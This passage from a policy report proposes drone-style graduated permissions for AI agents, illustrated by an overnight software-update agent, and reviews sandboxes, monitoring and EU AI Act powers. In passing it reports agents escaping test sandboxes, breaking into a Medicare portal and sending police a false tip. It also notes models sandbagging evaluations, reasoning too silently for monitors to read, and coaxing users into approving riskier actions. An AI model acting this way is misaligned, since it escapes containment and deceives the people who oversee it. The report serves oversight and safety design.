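A deployer could also design its safeguards so that the agent's motives don't matter. Since its July incident, AISI has held that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". For example, a sandbox with no network connection prevents both confused and scheming agents from reaching outside systems.

This is the most useful reply because it removes the need to predict what an agent wants. It also makes testing easier, because testers can try the boundary with a simple program instead of an agent that might spoil the result by suspecting a test.

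A sandbox works only where the deployer can draw a boundary and enforce it. For an agent that books medical appointments, no sandbox can prevent every misuse without preventing the bookings. People also make mistakes when they build boundaries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their test environments. An agent that fails at random may never find a small hole, but a capable agent with a reason to leave may search for one. If thousands of companies use the same sandbox software, a single hole could let all their agents out.

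Preparing every agent for the worst target it could reach would also be expensive, and it would be excessive for an agent that sorts holiday photographs. The deployer can reserve the expensive safeguards for agents that could reach something valuable, and reduce the others' access.

### Relying on what models cannot yet do

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited. The same reason can support ordinary permissions, because if an agent couldn't carry out a dangerous plan, it matters less whether the agent would want to.

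Limited ability prevented harm in AISI's July tests. The maintainer Mythos 5 was pressing rejected its code, and investigators found no real-world harm. In the later monitoring experiments, models also struggled to keep specified content out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. An agent that needs to reason at length to do something dangerous may therefore still reveal its plan in that reasoning.

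But this argument is much stronger for catastrophes than for smaller harms. The models that broke into the Medicare portal and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip could not have caused a catastrophe either. The argument offers little reassurance to a deployer worried about leaked files or wrong payments, because agents can already cause both.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also suddenly stop being a reliable way to monitor it. AISI used mathematics problems to measure how much models can work out without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it could only solve problems that would take about six. A deployer might have been right to rely on this kind of monitoring with the older models but wrong to rely on it with the new one a few months later, even if the monitor and the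 tasks had stayed the same.

A deployer that uses this argument should write down exactly what it believes the agent cannot do, and test that belief before each change of model. The test should give the model as much help and incentive to succeed as possible, since a model might deliberately underperform when a task looks like an evaluation. Even then, a failed attempt does not prove that the model is incapable of the task.

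## A graduated permission scheme for AI agents

A test of what an agent cannot do is only part of the evidence about it. Somebody still has to decide, from all the evidence, what the agent may do unwatched. In the European drone rules, that decision is a permission with limits, which an operator can widen as its evidence improves.

### What a drone permission covers

A national authority authorises an operator to fly a particular drone in a particular kind of place under particular procedures, rather than approving the drone for every use. A company that buys the same drone as its competitor still has to apply for its own authorisation.

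EASA explains that an operator must supply more evidence to fly a drone over a large city near an airport than to fly the same drone below 30 metres at a protected test range. If the evidence falls short, the operator can gather more, add safeguards, change the drone, or make the operation less risky, for example by moving it elsewhere.

A good record in easier conditions does not automatically count toward permission to operate in harder ones. Many drones fly safely in the "open" category, where pilots usually keep them in sight, but EASA gives operators in the "specific" category no automatic credit for those flights. Similarly, answering millions of questions as a chatbot does not show that a model can run a payroll.

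Operators do not need a new permission for every flight. One authorisation can cover several places if the operator meets the requirements in all of them. An operator with good enough procedures for drawing its own flight areas and buffers may get a generic authorisation that names no location. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects the proposed Part 108 to work similarly. Its *Beyond Line of Sight* describes approved operators flying in a broad range of environments without going back to the FAA each time. A broader permission depends more on the operator to judge each place correctly.

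### Schemes that grade the agent or the model

Several published schemes for AI grade the agent itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

1. The operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. The collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. The consultant gives advice while the agent leads.
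4. The approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
5. The observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for agents that companies build in-house, adopts these levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. It traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely.

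An agent's autonomy is a poor guide to its danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of things its tools let it do. One agent might search every file without asking but be unable to change any, while another might change files and browse the web but need approval at each step. In an approach close to SORA's, IMDA tells companies to assess each use of an agent, taking into account how much error the task tolerates, what data the agent can see, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

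Developers use capability thresholds to grade models. Feng and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated a model's ability to complete certain long tasks alone, such as AI research, as a sign of higher risk. They object that an agent may fail such a test only because it needs a user to click once to approve, and that if users would readily click, the agent is about as risky as one that passes. Developers can use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards everywhere, but a hospital cannot use them to decide whether to let the model rearrange its appointments.

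Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which are closer to drone permissions. A third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. But the certificate would go to the developer, whereas a drone authorisation goes to the operator. It would also limit how independently the agent acts, but not how much harm it may risk.

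Government guidance from 2026 is less formal. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to increase an agent's access and independence in phases, and to reduce both after failures. They leave each organisation to decide when an agent qualifies for the next phase.

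At least one company already sets an AI agent's permissions by type of task. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the mistake could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the easiest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of live software.

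CSIS comes closest to proposing the drone rules as a model for AI. It suggests Part 108 could be a model for "other autonomous systems" because they will also depend on networks of software, people and data services. It does not discuss AI agents or the European risk classes. The detailed comparison with AI agents is this report's own, and no regulator has endorsed it.

### An agent that updates software overnight

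Suppose a company with 500 employees wants an AI agent to update its internal software between one and five in the morning. The numbers in this example are illustrative. The company's programs rely on code libraries that outsiders maintain, and new versions of those libraries often fix security holes. A simple script can install most of these updates, so the company should use the agent only when an update breaks something and somebody has to adapt the company's own code.

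The company starts with twelve minor programs used by 50 employees, such as a meeting-room planner and the canteen menu. The agent may change their code but must run their tests before a change goes live. If a program still fails after three attempts, the agent restores the old version and leaves a note for the morning. If the restore fails too, it stops and alerts the engineer on call. On the scale that Feng and colleagues propose, this is roughly a level 4 agent whose approver is asleep. A level 5 agent would keep trying until it got past the obstacle, which the company wants to prevent.

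To work out the exposure, the company sets a target that the agent should cause employees to lose, on average, less than one hour of work in total per night. On the worst night, the agent would break all twelve programs, and the engineers would need the first two hours of the working day to repair them. Fifty people would each lose two hours, for a total of 100 hours. The company can therefore tolerate fewer than one such night in 100.

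Money and personal records need their own scales for exposure. The company keeps both at zero by choosing programs that handle neither. It also has to check what the programs can access, because a new library runs with the permissions of the program that uses it. If the meeting-room planner can read the staff directory, a malicious library in the planner could read it too, so the company should remove that access or leave the planner out.

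The agent also has duties to other people. It skips any program that an engineer has locked, and warns anyone still using a program before restarting it. If it finds a fault in an outside library, it drafts a report, and an engineer decides in the morning whether to send it, because the library's maintainer may already receive more reports than one person can read.

For containment, the agent works in a sandbox with no internet connection and takes libraries from an internal copy that the company has checked. Its credentials give it access to only the twelve programs and expire at five. If it tries to reach anything else, a separate program ends the session, cancels the credentials and restores the previous evening's versions of the programs. The agent has no permission to change the databases, because restoring old code would not repair damaged data.

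The six agencies describe how a similar agent could go wrong. An organisation gives its security-patching agent broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The company in the example can prevent this by having its agent accept tasks only from a queue its engineers control, and by storing the logs where the agent cannot change them.

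The company counts a night as a loss of control if the agent triggers the cut-off or leaves a program broken, even if nobody is inconvenienced. By the rule of three, 300 nights without a loss of control would support a rate below one in 100 nights. That would take about ten months on the real systems, but 20 copies running four-hour nights in parallel would finish in 60 hours. The testers deliberately include faulty libraries, expired passwords and full disks. Once the agent starts real work, an engineer reads all its changes each morning for the first month.

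The company calls this permission Level 2 because it allows a loss of up to 10² hours and at most one loss of control in 10² nights. Each higher level allows ten times as many lost hours but only a tenth the rate of loss of control. Dayos would not let its own agent do this job, because it involves releasing live software. The company can justify allowing it only because few people use these programs and the old versions are easy to restore.

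### One step up and one trigger for withdrawal

Next, the company wants the agent to maintain 60 programs that all 500 employees use. A bad night could now waste 1,000 hours, so this is Level 3, and the company needs evidence that the agent loses control less than once in 1,000 nights. That would require 3,000 clean nights, which would take more than eight years on the real systems or 25 days on 20 copies.

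Nearly all the evidence would therefore come from tests, which the agent may recognise as tests. The company also asks for 60 real nights in a row without a loss of control. That record alone would only rule out a loss of control as often as one night in 20, but it would give some indication of whether the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests.

The company could cover all 60 programs more easily by giving the agent credentials for only six each night, chosen so that no more than 50 people depend on them. A failure on any one night would then lose at most 100 hours, and the Level 2 evidence would be enough if the new programs resembled the first twelve. A fault that stayed hidden for several nights could still spread to more programs, so the engineers would need to check each batch before the agent started the next.

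The agent would need a separate permission for the customer booking website, because the site holds personal data and takes payments, and the agent has no record of handling either safely.

The company withdraws the permission automatically if the agent tries to reach a system outside its list, even if the cut-off stops it, so nobody has to argue for the withdrawal during a busy week. While the permission is withdrawn, the agent may prepare updates on a copy, but an engineer has to install them. The company restores the permission only after it finds the cause and the agent passes the 300-night test again. Some alarms will be false, for instance when a newly installed library tries to contact its maker's server. The company would then lose a few nights of updates, which is tolerable as long as engineers can install urgent ones themselves.

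A new model or tool also suspends the permission until the agent passes the test again. The suspension isn't a penalty, and at 60 hours per test it need not cause much delay.

| Condition | Its job for drones | What carries over | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Separate normal flight from trouble | Fixed hours, a fixed list of programs and a prepared response to failure | Permissions replace lines on a map |
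| Exposure | Limits how many people a crash could kill | Grading by the worst outcome, in steps of ten | Lost hours, money and records need separate scales |
| Duties to others | Prevent collisions with crewed aircraft | Checking for other people's work and giving way | An engineer decides what goes to outsiders |
| Containment | Keeps a runaway drone away from people nearby | A cut-off that the agent does not control | The cut-off must also restore working software |
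| Evidence | Shows how rarely the operator loses control | The rule of three and deliberate faults | Real work must confirm the tests, and a new model starts again |
| Level | Matches the required confidence to the danger | More exposure requires a lower failure rate | The company has to choose its own target |
| Step up | Allows flights over more people after a clean record | Wider access for similar work | Most of the evidence comes from copies |
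| Withdrawal | Stops flights when a fault comes to light | Suspension until someone finds the cause | The agent's credentials lapse automatically |

### What the EU can already do

The company in the example approved its own agent. For agents that could harm outsiders, a public authority might be a better judge, and the EU already has some of the necessary powers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

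*Article 91* lets the European Commission request documents and information from a model's provider. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, with independent experts if necessary, and the Commission can request access to it, including its source code. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers a commitment to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make it binding, which is the nearest equivalent to a permission with conditions.

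All these powers concern the model and its provider. The European Commission can consider a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. The Commission could ask a developer to withdraw the model behind the overnight agent from the whole EU market, but these articles give it no procedure for approving one company's use of that model. The Act's rules on high-risk systems depend more on what a system is for, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in June that the Act does not need updating for AI agents.

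The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the first test of these powers. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of the models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

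On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

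Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because the break-ins happened during testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes the article that excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. This defence looks weaker if the developer was already selling or using the model. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

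*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Although the agents reached real companies, it is unclear whether an accidental escape would count as such testing, because the phrase refers to temporary trials outside the laboratory with human participants and prior approval.

Whatever the courts decide, a broad exemption for testing would be a mistake. Developers often test models with the usual safeguards switched off, so containment matters more during testing than in ordinary use. EASA asks for less evidence at a test range because few people are exposed there, but that reason would not hold if a drone could easily leave the range.

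The AI Office could not approve every agent in Europe. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If each of those 40 people decided two applications a week, one application from each of 10,000 companies would take them about two and a half years. National authorities could share the work, as they do for drones, but somebody else would still have to grant most low-risk permissions.

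### Deployer, insurer or auditor

Deployers know their own systems and can decide quickly. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels get a quick review, while those at higher levels go through an impact assessment or technical testing. MSD will not enable the highest levels until it has software that enforces its policies while an agent is running. But a deployer benefits from approving an agent and may bear only part of the harm it causes. At the very least, a manager whose budget benefits from an agent should not approve it.

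An insurer has a stronger reason to be careful, because it pays for some of its mistakes. It could charge less for an agent with a tested cut-off, which would give deployers a reason to build one. But it would care mainly about the losses it covers, which probably don't include a detective's time spent on a false tip. Shared failures are another problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies for £100,000 each. Ten unrelated claims in a year would cost £1 million, but a fault in a model they all use could cost £100 million in one morning. The insurer might exclude such faults, leaving companies without cover when they most need it. SORA offers no guidance on this because it excludes insurance and liability.

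An independent auditor could compare many deployments and recognise a weakness it had seen elsewhere. Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as AISI, nonprofits such as METR, or private companies could issue their certificates. If deployers choose and pay the auditor, though, lenient auditors may get more business. Refusing a certificate also has little effect unless customers, insurers or the law require one.

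It seems best to combine self-declaration, audits and decisions by a public authority, roughly as SORA does with its three levels of assurance. A deployer could declare that its Level 2 agent meets the conditions and keep the evidence for inspection. An auditor could check Level 3 agents. A public authority would decide whether to approve agents whose failure could seriously harm people outside the company, which would require a new law. Insurers could refuse to cover agents that lacked the appropriate approval.

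### Whether the numbers mean anything

The figures in the example are arguably too precise. Nobody knows that a bad night will take up 100 hours, and the company chose the one-hour target itself. The six agencies warn that reliably validating agents' security is "nearly impossible" because existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions.

Small errors matter little in a scheme with tenfold steps. If the company loses 200 hours to a bad night instead of 100, its average loss is at most two hours a night, which it can probably accept. The error could be much larger if the agent behaves differently at work than in tests. The company then has to rely on the sandbox and the narrow credentials, which limit the damage even if the estimated failure rate is wrong.

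Measuring the wrong thing is worse, and CSIS criticises the proposed Part 108 for doing so. The FAA would partly use population density to decide which drones must detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Low-flying aircraft can be common over thinly populated land, so density is a poor guide to collision risk.

The example contains a similar mistake. The company judged the canteen menu harmless because it counted only lost working hours, money and personal records. But a menu may list allergens, and a faulty update could hide a warning about peanuts. No calculation would reveal this risk unless somebody asked what employees use the menu for. EASA warns operators not to treat SORA as a checklist, and the company should not treat its own assessment as one either. It should take the menu off the list.

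### Cost and delay

American drone operators have waited a long time for a standing permission to fly beyond line of sight. The FAA convened an advisory committee in June 2021 and received 70 recommendations, but more than five years later the rule was still not final. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, according to CSIS, the line-of-sight rule hampered flights that could have surveyed long stretches of flooded road and taken supplies to isolated communities. An AI rule that took five years would come too late for the many models released in the meantime.

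Delay can also make software less safe. While a company waits for permission to use its overnight agent, its programs may keep security holes that attackers already know about.

Most of the delay for routine work is avoidable. An authority could publish fixed lists of conditions for common agent jobs, like Europe's standard scenarios for drones, and let deployers declare that they will follow them. The conditions should specify results, such as a cut-off that works within a second, and leave the choice of technology to the deployer. CSIS recommends this approach for drones, and it matters more for AI because the technology changes faster.

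Some deployers would ignore the scheme, especially if approval was slow. CSIS reports that drones breached restricted airspace near American football stadiums more than 2,800 times in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017. An unlicensed agent inside a company's network would be much harder to spot than a drone over a stadium.

### Permissions that only ever widen

Each clean record is an argument for giving an agent more access, and few people inside a company have a reason to argue for less. Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reports that industry officials already describe the coming American drone rule as "a starting point, not the finish line".

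In an example from the six agencies, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm.

An expiry date on the agent's access would help, because somebody would have to justify renewing it. Automatic withdrawal would help more. But a company may find withdrawal too expensive if it has dismissed the engineers who used to do the work, or if they have forgotten how. It could have its engineers install the updates themselves one night a month to stay in practice. This would reduce the savings from using the agent, but the threat of withdrawal would not be credible without it.

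### Approving every action, or waiting

Having a person approve everything an agent does, as some people would prefer, can require many reviewers. One fast agent can keep six reviewers busy, so a company might need six people working overnight to supervise updates to a meeting-room planner. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with its own aims could exploit inattentive users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

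Approval works better when it is rarely required. The six agencies recommend it for actions that are hard to reverse or would have a large effect, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, which could reveal approval fatigue.

The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive, and to plan for unexpected behaviour until security practices and testing methods mature. They stop short of the more cautious view that all unwatched operation should wait. Their advice is sound, given the escapes of 2026 and the signs that agents are becoming harder to monitor. It would allow the company to try its agent on the meeting-room planner but not yet on the booking website, even after 300 clean nights on the planner.
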